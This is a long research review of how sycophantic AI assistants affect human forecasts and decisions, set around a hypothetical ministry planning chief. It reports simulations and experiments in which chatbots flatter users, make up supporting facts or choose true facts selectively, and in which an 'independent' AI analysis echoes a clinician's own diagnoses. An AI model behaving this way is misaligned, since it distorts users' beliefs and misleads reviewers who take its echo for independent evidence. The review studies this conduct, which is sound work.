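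The groups also dropped out at different rates. The final confidence rating was missing for 16.1% of the random-sequence group but 1.8% of the confirming group, perhaps because random sequences were frustrating. This difference could distort the averages, but it can't explain the main results. Even if every missing person in the random group had gained 100 points of confidence, the group's average would still have fallen by about 32. And if a fifth of that group had left without answering and would all have failed, its discovery rate would still have been about 24%, four times the default rate.

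This game is very different from a forecast about troops. It took about five minutes, paid $1.10 and had a fixed rule, so the assistant could generate examples whenever it needed them, but no assistant can draw random examples of what will happen next June. Participants also had no expertise and no other source of information, whereas the chief has both, as well as a stronger prior that might be harder to change. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that the task was abstract and low-stakes, and they don't know whether the effect would be weaker or stronger for deeply held beliefs.

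### Spirals in repeated conversation

The chief may discuss the standoff with her assistant many times before the deadline, and each answer can shape what she says next. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulate this kind of feedback. They wanted to explain why some people leave long chatbot conversations convinced of outlandish things. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 such cases.

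The simulated user starts at 50% on a yes-or-no question. In each round she states an opinion, choosing "yes" or "no" in proportion to her current belief. The chatbot privately samples two facts, each pointing toward the truth with probability 3/5. With probability π it replies sycophantically, giving whichever answer most strengthens the opinion she just stated, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random. She assumes every reply is an honest random fact and updates by Bayes' rule.

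Each reply has a likelihood ratio of 3/5 ÷ 2/5 = 1.5, so the user needs 12 more replies on one side than on the other to reach 99% confidence. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π and counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with one that was always sycophantic, because the user became certain of whatever she had happened to say early on. Even at π = 0.1, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot.

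Fabrication explains only part of this. When Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, false certainty was less common than with a sycophantic one at every value of π above zero. Unlike random errors, sycophantic replies build on one another, because each one makes the user more likely to repeat the opinion that prompted it.

#### A chatbot that only tells the truth

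In the next simulation, the chatbot could not make things up and could only choose which of its two true facts to mention. This made false certainty less common, but its rate still rose with π and was significantly above the baseline even at π = 0.1.

In the model, a chatbot can strengthen a false belief by choosing which true facts to present. Suppose the user favours the false answer. An impartial chatbot gives her a fact that supports it 40% of the time, so the evidence gradually moves her back toward the truth. A selective chatbot can support her whenever at least one of its two facts points the wrong way, which happens 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. Because that is more than half, the evidence she sees moves her further from the truth. When she favours the true answer, the chatbot can support her 84% of the time, so truthfulness still helps, and more conversations end well than badly.

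The selective chatbot has only two facts to choose from in each round. With ten, it could find support for the false answer 99.4% of the time, so the requirement to be truthful would hardly restrain it. A language model with a search tool can draw on many more than ten facts about a border dispute.

#### A user who has been warned

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often. She has to work out both that rate, π, and the answer from the same replies. The warning helped a great deal. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the vertical axis of the chart for warned users runs only to 0.015, compared with 0.6 for unwarned users.

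Still, sycophancy raised the rate of false certainty significantly for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5. A run of supportive replies could mean that she is right or that the chatbot is flattering her, and at moderate values of π she can't easily tell which. The rate fell again from about 0.6 upward, because the replies followed her changes of opinion so closely that she noticed and stopped relying on them. Her confidence then stayed near 50%, so she avoided false certainty but was no better informed.

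When the chatbot was truthful and the user was warned, the rate was significantly above the baseline when π was 0.2 or higher. The truthful chatbot misled warned users more often than the one that made things up did. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selecting among true facts is harder to detect statistically than inventing things.

They compare the warned user to a judge who knows exactly how a prosecutor gathers evidence and still convicts more often because of that evidence. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. Without further evidence, the judge would acquit everyone. If the prosecutor orders a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, each flagged defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, and the judge convicts all 60.

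The judge in this example always has the probabilities right, which suggests a more reassuring reading of the results for warned users. When a perfect reasoner with correct assumptions reaches 99% confidence, she is right at least 99 times in 100. Starting from 50%, she can therefore become that sure of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the values of π she thought possible. No warning could reduce that rate to zero, because even an impartial source occasionally produces a misleading run of facts. In this model, most of the damage comes from falsely assuming that the chatbot is impartial, and the warning removes that assumption.

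The simulations can't show how often this happens to real users. Chandra and colleagues take 50–70% as a rough estimate of π for leading models, based on work by Fanous and colleagues in 2025. But the best models of August 2026 barely shifted toward their users' views in conversation, so a much lower figure may now be realistic for them. A ministry also has sources that the simulated user lacks, such as cables and news reports. These can break the loop if they keep arriving and the chief doesn't pass them all through the assistant.

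### Readers who know they have seen one side

Real people may also respond to a warning less well than a perfect reasoner would. Chandra and colleagues mention two users who came to suspect their chatbots of flattery but kept spiralling. Older experiments that didn't involve AI give a better idea of how common such failures are.

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave 137 students summaries of six legal disputes and asked them to predict how many of 20 jurors, who had read both sides' arguments, would favour the plaintiff. Some students read only one side's arguments and were reminded each time that the jurors had seen more. The arguments added no facts to the summary and were easy to anticipate, so they closely resemble an echo.

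Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 votes on average, and those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. These students were also more confident than those who had read both sides, giving slightly narrower ranges around their predictions. But they were no more accurate, and those who read only the plaintiff's arguments were less accurate. The bias was largest when the two sides were about equally persuasive. For a forecaster, these are the questions with probabilities near 50%, where it is easiest to write a one-sided page for either outcome.

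The experiment in Enke (2020), *What You See Is All There Is*, helps explain why knowing about the selection isn't enough. Participants estimated the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them every remaining number on the side they had guessed, adding others only if needed to bring the total shown to three. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it before starting.

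In one round, the first number was 150, and the computer then showed 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so a careful participant would count each as 70, the average of 50, 70 and 90, and answer 110. Someone who averaged only the visible numbers would answer 130. The mean answer was 119, compared with 110 in a control group whose screens showed the two missing numbers as 70s.

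That mean of 119 mostly combines two groups of people. Only about half the participants used a consistent method from round to round, but 87% of those either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them completely. Six rounds of practice, with the right answers revealed afterwards, didn't help. Harder arithmetic made the neglect worse, even when the missing numbers were just as easy to infer. Enke concludes that for many people the missing numbers never come to mind, especially when they are busy working with the visible ones. A chief busy checking three true claims about currency, fuel and history may overlook missing information in the same way.

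If people err mainly because they don't think of what is missing, prompting them to think of it should help. An on-screen reminder of the numbers participants couldn't see cut Enke's measure of neglect by about half. Brenner and colleagues got a larger improvement by asking students, before they made a prediction, whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap between the predictions of students who had read the plaintiff's case and those who had read the defendant's shrank from 7.1 votes to 2.7, even though each student had still read only one side.

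## Experiments on people who decide or forecast with AI advice

In the largest experiment on sycophantic advice, an assistant that favored its users' views still moved them away from their first view and made them slightly more accurate. In a smaller experiment, managers who consulted ChatGPT made worse forecasts than before. These results are compatible because each team compared its assistant with a different alternative, and only one team measured whether the assistant agreed with its users.

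If an assistant echoed people's beliefs, those who expected the rival to withdraw and those who expected it to stay would both become more confident, and the two groups' views would move further apart. An assistant with its own bias, such as relying too much on a rising share price, would move everyone in the same direction. To distinguish these effects, researchers have to record each person's view before the advice, track the two groups separately, and compare them with people who got no advice.

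### Managers forecasting a share price

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chip company Nvidia one month ahead. Each participant looked at a recent price chart and made a private forecast. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to discuss the stock in small groups or to consult ChatGPT, with instructions not to talk to their peers. Everyone then submitted a revised forecast.

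Executives who used ChatGPT raised their stock price forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while those who talked in discussion groups lowered theirs by about $2.20 (Çelebi, 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*). A month later, the revised forecasts were less accurate than the originals for the ChatGPT users and more accurate for the discussion groups. The ChatGPT users also gave more forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence. That is a weak measure, because a forecast copied from ChatGPT would include any decimals it gave.

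Everyone forecast the same stock, so the experiment provides far fewer than 300 independent tests. If Nvidia had risen sharply that month, the extra $5.11 might have counted as an improvement, and the discussion groups would have looked too cautious.

The researchers also didn't measure whether ChatGPT deferred to the managers. One of their explanations is that it extended the stock's past rise into the future, without current market data to correct it. That bias wouldn't depend on what the managers believed. But managers who already expected a rise may have said so and received a more optimistic answer as a result, and an average shift of $5.11 is consistent with either explanation. No group reconsidered its forecasts without colleagues or ChatGPT, so some of the gap may come from colleagues improving each other's forecasts.

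The comparison with colleagues is still useful for an institution, because the planning chief could also ask a colleague, who has reasons to disagree with her that an assistant lacks. Parra-Moyano and coauthors recommend consulting both the AI and colleagues, with people discussing the question after the AI has given its assessment.

### When even a biased assistant helps

An earlier experiment, reported in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), gave a much more favourable result. In November 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4-Turbo, the researchers asked 991 people recruited online to forecast six quantities for the end of December, including the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble and the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea.

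Every participant had a chat assistant. One group used a version of GPT-4-Turbo that followed principles from Tetlock's work on superforecasters. Another used a version instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, which are how often similar events happened in the past. The control group used DaVinci-003, a much weaker model instructed not to forecast.

People with the careful assistant made errors 24% smaller than the control group's, and people with the biased assistant made errors 28% smaller. The second result is surprising because the biased assistant forecast poorly on its own. When the researchers asked both assistants directly for a forecast, the biased one overestimated the sea arrivals by 471% and the careful one by 20%. The biased one was also less accurate on the other five questions.

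A question about the Bitcoin network's hash rate, a measure of its computing speed, explains most of this result. The right answer was enormous. Many participants guessed far too low, some perhaps because they had confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price, and the biased assistant's users happened to guess much higher. Without that question, the gains were 41% for the careful assistant and 29% for the biased one. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to exclude it after seeing the data, so the ranking of the two assistants is less secure than the finding that both beat the control.

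With the same exclusion, the biased assistant reduced the average person's error from 0.67 to 0.47 (in standard deviations of the control group's errors), but it nearly doubled the error of the group's median forecast, from 0.15 to 0.28. Presumably its advice kept individuals from making wild guesses but pulled many of them in the same wrong direction. That shared error shifts the median, whereas wild guesses on both sides tend to cancel out. A manager who looked only at individual errors would have concluded that the assistant was helping.

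These results are now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4-Turbo had no internet access and today's systems forecast far better. They also can't show whether people do better with an assistant than alone, because the control group had an assistant too, and a poor one. The results aren't evidence about echoing either, because Schoenegger and colleagues didn't ask for a forecast before the conversation, and few participants are likely to have had a firm view on how many commercial flights would be operating worldwide on 31 December. Someone with no idea of the answer can benefit from almost any informed estimate, even one from a source that is often wrong.

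### Using AI to check a guess

The planning chief does have an idea of the answer, and may use the assistant to check it. The worst results for people who do this come from *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026). In the main part of this pilot, 78 adults in Berkeley, California, worked in teams of three but entered individual forecasts. Each team answered ten questions drawn from 30 on Polymarket, a market where people bet real money on events. Twelve teams worked without AI, and 14 had access to one of four language models, ranging from a small version of Llama 3.1 to Gemini 3 Pro.

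Afterwards, Ming sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they had used it. Scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 25.

| Forecasters | People | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 35 | 14.7 |
| Adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the model to check a prior guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
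| The four models alone | – | 5.5 |
| Polymarket's own prices | – | 3.5 |

The people who checked a prior guess, whom Ming calls Validators, did much worse than unaided people and would have done better by saying 50% every time. Ming's notes suggest that they used the model to reinforce their reasoning rather than challenge it, which is how an echo would be expected to harm a forecaster.

But the group had only nine people, and the 95% confidence interval for its mean runs from 20.6 to 42.7. Ming also didn't assign anyone to a style of use, so the nine successful collaborators may have done better because they were already better forecasters. They scored much higher on a questionnaire about intellectual humility, and humility was the strongest predictor of accuracy among the unaided participants.

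The fairest comparison is between everyone who had an AI assistant and everyone who didn't. The 42 people with AI averaged about 13.6 when the three groups are weighted by size, barely better than the 14.7 for people without it. The large differences appear only when the people with AI are sorted into those three groups.

The unaided scores are also suspiciously uniform. Their confidence interval, 14.4 to 15.0, implies that nearly all 35 people scored within about two points of the average. Yet each answered only ten questions, and giving a 90% chance to a single event that doesn't happen adds about eight points to the score. Ming acknowledges that the variation within groups was low and calls the findings preliminary. She also excluded one participant whose Brier score was negative, which is impossible and suggests an error in the data.

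The pilot therefore can't establish that checking a guess with AI makes forecasts worse. Ming plans to test this in a larger replication by randomly assigning how people use the assistant, where feasible. The order of steps may matter more than the checking itself. In a procedure called a hybrid confirmation tree, for example, the machine answers without seeing the person's guess, so it can't simply repeat that guess.

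A side experiment tested an assistant that withheld answers and asked questions instead. Nine of its 30 users reasoned back and forth with it, compared with nine of 42 in the main study, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The people who would otherwise have copied an answer scored 14.9, about the same as unaided people. Users rated their satisfaction with the assistant at 1 or 2 out of 10.

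### A large test of sycophantic advice

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, ran the experiment best suited to detecting an echo. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 American adults online and gave each ten decision tasks drawn at random from a set of 30. Participants split money between savings and shares, estimated a tax bill, or chose how much of $3 to give a stranger. The researchers took all 30 tasks from an earlier study by other economists and left out only one of that study's tasks, so they had little room to pick tasks likely to produce a particular result.

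After reading about a task, participants said which of two directions they were leaning in. Some, chosen at random, then went straight to their final decision, while the others first chatted for about three minutes with an assistant that ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The chat began with a prewritten message that described the task and stated the participant's leaning, such as "I'm leaning toward keeping more in savings." Only 14% of people edited the message, so nearly every chat included a stated belief.

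The assistant was clearly sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, identify the arguments on each side in about 10,000 conversations. On average, 62% of the assistant's arguments supported the user's leaning and 38% opposed it. In all 30 tasks, the assistant also agreed more than it disagreed and flattered more than it criticised. Research assistants who checked 160 of the conversations agreed with Claude 79% of the time about which arguments appeared, more often than they agreed with one another.

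#### Choices moved toward the middle

Despite this, the two camps moved closer together. Among people who had no chat, the average choices of those leaning one way and those leaning the other were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The chat reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and both camps contributed almost equally. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the narrowing was at least marginally significant in ten of them. Only one task, which asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, showed an at least marginally significant widening.

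On the seven tasks that had a correct answer, the chat reduced the average error by 0.12 standard deviations, so at least some of the movement was toward the correct answers.

One of the published conversations shows how an agreeable assistant can have this effect. A participant with $1,000 to invest was leaning toward savings. The assistant approved, asked how the participant would feel about a 15% fall in the share fund, and approved again when the participant said it would hurt. But it also said a small holding in shares could bring some gain and suggested an 80/20 split, and the participant put $200 into shares. Claude rated the assistant's agreement at 8 out of 9, yet the advice included an option the participant hadn't mentioned.

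Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learn most from the arguments they have neglected, which tend to be those against their own leaning. For example, a user might have thought of three reasons for a choice and none against it, and the assistant might list those three along with two against. The list is 60% supportive, close to the average in the experiment, but only the two opposing arguments are new to the user.

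In the belief-updating task, participants had to estimate the probability that a marble came from a bag with 60% red marbles rather than one with 40%. They knew that the marble was red and that the experimenters had been twice as likely to choose the 40% bag. The correct answer is 43%. Someone who considers only the marble's colour will say 60%, and someone who considers only how the bag was chosen will say 33%. An assistant that mentions both facts moves each of them toward 43%, even if it dwells on the fact the user already favours.

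In a second task close to forecasting, people had to say what $100 invested in an American share index would be worth after three years. Neither this task nor the marble task showed significant polarisation. Each had only about 170 people per condition, so the estimate for each task alone is imprecise, and averages across wider groups of tasks are more reliable. On average, the gap shrank by 0.18 across the seven tasks with a correct answer, which include the marbles, and by 0.15 across the five financial tasks, which include the share index, though the second result was only marginally significant.

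An assistant can help more easily with the tasks that have correct answers than with most forecasts. In one, participants had to predict a company's earnings, but they were given the formula, which yields $84,000, so the assistant could help with the arithmetic. No formula gives the probability that a rival will withdraw its troops, so an assistant may be less able to help the chief.

#### Making the assistant more sycophantic

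Some participants chatted with an assistant that had an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning and in the reasons they gave. The share of supporting arguments was 77% with this instruction and 62% without it. Because participants were assigned at random, the difference shows the effect of additional sycophancy.

The table gives each version's effect compared with no chat, in standard deviations. The figures adjust for differences between people and tasks, which is why the first is 0.21 rather than 0.22.

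| Outcome | Ordinary assistant | More sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two camps' choices | −0.21 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Gap between the two camps' confidence in one direction | −0.05 (not significant) | +0.12 |
| Error on tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Certainty on tasks with a correct answer | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Certainty on other tasks | +0.12 | +0.19 |

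The extra sycophancy removed nearly all of the moderating effect on choices, but it didn't push choices further apart than they were with no chat. This result, which Conlon and Schwardmann emphasise, is reassuring about decisions.

The second row is less reassuring, and it matters more for forecasting. Participants rated how sure they were that the right answer lay on one side of a threshold, for example that the right amount to give was above $1.50. After they talked to the more sycophantic assistant, the two camps' ratings were further apart than without a chat. This is the pattern an echo would produce, but it did not appear in what people chose. A forecast is the same kind of rating, since the chief's 70% is how sure she is that the rival will withdraw.

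The accuracy result is less clear. Without the adjustment for people and tasks, the more sycophantic assistant reduced errors by a significant 0.10, not detectably different from the ordinary assistant's 0.12. With the adjustment, the reduction was only 0.04. Either way, users of the more sycophantic assistant were at least as certain of their answers as users of the ordinary one, so their certainty was a poor guide to how much the assistant had helped them.

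The results also depended on the underlying model. With the extra instruction, GPT-4o still moved the camps' choices closer together, by 0.09, while GPT-5.2 had no significant effect. Without that instruction, GPT-5.2 moderated choices at least as much as GPT-4o did. The newer model may have been better at following its instructions, which would make its users more dependent on whoever writes those instructions.

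Across tasks and conversations, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than the assistant's agreement did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. This fits the view that selective arguments harm forecasts more than flattery does.

#### What experts expected

Before publishing, Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. About 85% correctly predicted that the assistant would be sycophantic. But 82% expected a sycophantic assistant to push the camps apart, and only 10% expected it to bring them together by as much as it did. Senior researchers did no better than junior ones, and computer scientists did no better than economists.

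Most of the experts who predicted the direction correctly were wrong about the reason. Nearly three quarters of them expected more sycophancy to make people more moderate, but it made them less moderate. Only six of the 249 predicted both that the ordinary assistant would moderate choices and that its sycophancy would work against this.

#### Other models and what users want

To check whether the ordinary assistant was unusually low in sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 54 other models from eight companies. All 54 gave more arguments supporting the leaning than opposing it, but about 65% were less sycophantic than the ordinary assistant, and none was as sycophantic as the more sycophantic one. Sycophancy showed no clear upward trend after 2024.

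This comparison covers people who mention a leaning while asking for advice, not people who assign the assistant a task. Botas and colleagues found that every model they tested leaned further toward the user on tasks than in conversation. If the chief writes "assess why the rival will back down", the share of supporting arguments may be far above 62% and could approach 100%, even without special instructions from the developer.

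Conlon and Schwardmann also found little sign that users want more sycophancy. On five-point scales, people rated the more sycophantic assistant 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that difference was only marginally significant. These small effects suggest that developers would gain little by adding sycophancy, but they don't show that users would welcome less of it, because nobody in the experiment tried a version less sycophantic than usual.

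People were more likely to want to chat with the AI about tasks that were complex or had a correct answer. They did not seek advice mainly where it would polarise them. People who used AI at least weekly moved toward the middle by 0.26, compared with 0.10 for others. They may have learned to discount the AI's agreement with them, or they may ask better questions.

### Opinions that people already hold

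Participants in that experiment formed their leanings minutes before the chat. Political opinions are harder to change, because people have often held them for years and identify with them. In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four language models and four political topics. They report that sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their confidence.

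According to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models had no effect on attitudes in these experiments, and chatbots instructed to be sycophantic or to disagree changed them only some of the time. So the evidence that sycophancy can entrench an opinion is stronger than the evidence that ordinary assistants do so.

The standard models also didn't moderate political opinions, although the ordinary assistant had moderated choices about money and marbles. One plausible reason is that people already know the main arguments about a contested political question, so an assistant that repeats both sides teaches them little. Another is that they don't want to change their minds. The experiments don't separate these explanations, and both could apply to the chief.

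Rathje and colleagues worry more about demand for sycophantic AI than Conlon and Schwardmann do. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* quotes their conclusion that people prefer sycophantic AI and don't notice its sycophancy, which could create echo chambers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which covers interpersonal advice, also concludes that users prefer it. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the larger experiment, where people slightly disliked extra sycophancy. People may prefer an assistant that agrees with them to one that challenges them, yet find that ordinary assistants already agree enough.

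### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in the comparison groups. Conlon and Schwardmann compared advice with no advice, Schoenegger and colleagues compared it with advice from a much weaker model, and Parra-Moyano and colleagues compared it with a conversation among peers. An assistant can easily improve on no advice and still be worse than a good colleague. Which comparison matters to the ministry depends on what the assistant replaces. If the chief would otherwise have decided alone, the larger experiment is the better guide. If she would have asked the colleague who puts the chance of withdrawal at 50%, the Nvidia experiment is closer to her situation, despite its faults.

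The amount of information in the advice also varied. Ordinary people forecasting the number of flights in the air, or working out a tax bill, had a lot to learn from a language model. The managers forecasting Nvidia's price probably had less to learn, since they had already seen the chart and ChatGPT lacked current market data. The advice was least informative in the number game that Batista and Griffiths used, where an assistant that picked examples to fit the player's guess supplied almost no useful information, yet players became more confident. On this reading, sycophancy always does some harm, and an assistant improves a forecast only when the new information outweighs that harm.

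If that is right, experts should benefit less than the public from the same answer. In the earlier example of a list with three arguments for a choice and two against, a user who hadn't thought of the two objections learns something from them. An analyst who has followed the border dispute for months already knows all five arguments, so only the list's balance and approving tone can influence her. She can ignore these if she realises that they depend on how she worded her question, but the experiments on one-sided evidence suggest that many people don't make that correction.

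Experts can also get more out of an assistant because they can ask narrower questions, notice weak supporting arguments, and request data that a layperson wouldn't know existed. None of these studies compared experts with novices on the same questions and the same assistant. Schoenegger and colleagues compared more and less skilled forecasters and found no difference in how much they gained, but they measured skill with a few short questions, and none of their participants were experts in the forecasting topics.

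The remaining difference is how much people have at stake in their first view. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants lost nothing by changing their minds. Their initial leaning earned them no money, no colleague knew about it, and their final choice could affect a bonus of a few dollars. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identity or ego is involved, and cite the work on politics and personal conflict as suggestive evidence.

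### Professionals with a position to defend

The chief has a larger stake than any participant in these experiments. She may have told the minister that the rival will back down, and the ministry may have repeated this to allies. Changing the estimate would mean admitting a mistake and perhaps moving troops. The managers who forecast Nvidia's price were professionals, but they had made their first forecasts in private and had no employer's position to defend.

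None of the studies gave AI advice to professionals who had already committed to an official forecast, so the effect on them is unknown. It could be worse than in the laboratory, because officials who need arguments for their existing position can ask the AI for only those. It could also be milder, because analysts who must justify their estimates to sceptical readers may want to hear objections early and can ask a model for them privately.

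A suitable experiment would recruit analysts who have signed an estimate on a question that will resolve within months. Researchers would randomly assign them to work with no assistant, an ordinary assistant, or one that hasn't seen their estimate. They would record each analyst's private probability before and after working on the question, along with the next official estimate, and score all of these once the outcome is known.

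Collecting both numbers is important because they may change by different amounts. After reading a balanced answer, the chief might privately drop from 70% to 55% but still use the three supporting arguments to defend 70% in committee. The laboratory participants each gave only one answer, so the existing experiments couldn't have detected such a difference.

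## Automation bias and the limits of human review

A ministry usually has other people read the planning chief's estimate before acting on it, and many institutions expect them to catch an AI system's mistakes too. Research on automation bias suggests they will catch fewer than hoped. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to stop looking for errors, because a machine produced it.

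### Errors of commission and omission

A person makes a commission error by acting on a machine's wrong recommendation, and an omission error by missing a problem that the machine didn't flag. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gives a military example of commission errors. In 2003, two accidents with the Patriot missile system killed three people after an automated aid made an error and crews relied on the automated settings, as they usually did. An analyst would make an omission error if she relied on software to flag unusual troop movements and overlooked one that it missed.

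The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment on both errors in 1999. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, 80 students used a simple flight simulator in which they tracked a moving target, watched gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a point on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six, and it also gave six wrong instructions.

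Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the screen, and 23% followed all six.

Participants underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% on average when it was 94%. Both kinds of error were instead associated with a feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments.

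The trade magazine Aviation Today (2000) treated the results as cause for alarm about cockpit design. But students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. The aid improved overall performance while causing mistakes that people rarely made on their own, so an institution that looks only at average accuracy could miss those mistakes.

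### Why experience and instructions are not enough

Skitka tested whether adding a second person or telling people to check would reduce these errors, using another 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. She told some of them that they must verify the aid's instructions, and for half of the crews the word "Verify" appeared beside every instruction. None of this detectably reduced either kind of error. Explaining the two kinds of error to students cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it had no effect on omissions.

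The experiment had only 96 crews spread over a dozen conditions, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The second crew member was also distracted by a set of multiplication problems, although the officials who read the chief's memo will have other work too.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the research and concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions can't prevent it. It attributes much of the bias to attention. When people have several things to do, they attend less to whatever the machine is handling. This is often sensible, because the machine is usually right. Telling people to check the machine's work also doesn't give them more time to do it. Skitka's result on training suggests that it can still reduce the bias.

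The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of those cases wrong.

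Doctors also make these errors with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which physicians could choose to consult ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 participants had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases, and about 70% of them consulted the model. One group got error-free suggestions, while the researchers inserted clinically significant mistakes into the other group's. The second group's diagnostic reasoning was significantly worse, so the course did not fully protect them from bad advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it measures the harm from bad advice but not whether access to ChatGPT helps or hurts overall.

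### AI advice in military judgments

Horowitz and Kahn tested AI advice on a national security task with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right.

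Reliance on the AI first rose and then fell with people's background in AI, an index of their knowledge, familiarity and experience. Those with the least background had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. That chance peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background and dropped to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI become overconfident about it, then learn its limits as they learn more.

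The curve shows how often people changed their answers, though, and many of those changes were improvements. In the practice rounds, participants got an average of 2.65 out of five right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing, so most had good reason to accept help. The fall at the top of the curve is also based on few people, because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

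Future officers did better than members of the public. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. When the AI gave wrong advice in an easy round, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences in practice scores and AI background. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, which is a sensible response.

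Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't confirm it. The cadets switched their answers about as rarely for a human analyst as for an AI, so they may have been surer of themselves. They also identified aircraft from visible features, with a guide to check against. The chief's reviewers have no comparable features or guide for judging a rival's intentions.

### When the person and the machine defer to each other

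In all of these experiments, the machine's advice was unrelated to what the person already believed, and people showed automation bias by deferring too much to it. A sycophantic machine shifts its advice too far toward the person's beliefs. If both happen in the same exchange, a person can treat her own belief as more authoritative because the machine repeated it.

When the chief's memo cites her page of reasons as an AI assessment, a deputy minister who reads it sees two sources, the chief and the AI. He can't know that the AI got its conclusion from the chief, because he doesn't see the prompt that introduced her belief into the analysis.

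Suppose the deputy starts at 50% and gives the chief's opinion a likelihood ratio of 2, which her record justifies and which takes him to 67%. He has heard that the best AI systems forecast as well as superforecasters, so he gives the AI assessment a ratio of 4, and his odds rise to 8 to 1, or 89%. But AI systems earned that reputation on neutral questions, and this assessment answered a leading one. If it only echoed the chief's opinion, its ratio was 1 and he should have stayed at 67%. If 67% was the right probability, his expected Brier score has worsened from 0.22 to 0.27, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

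The closest thing to a test of this comes from medicine. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 clinicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case independently and then compare its conclusions with theirs. They randomly assigned clinicians either to read the AI's analysis first or to enter their own diagnoses first. In the 58 cases they looked at afterwards, the AI's "independent" list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had. Among the clinicians who went first, 97% said that seeing the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their own list.

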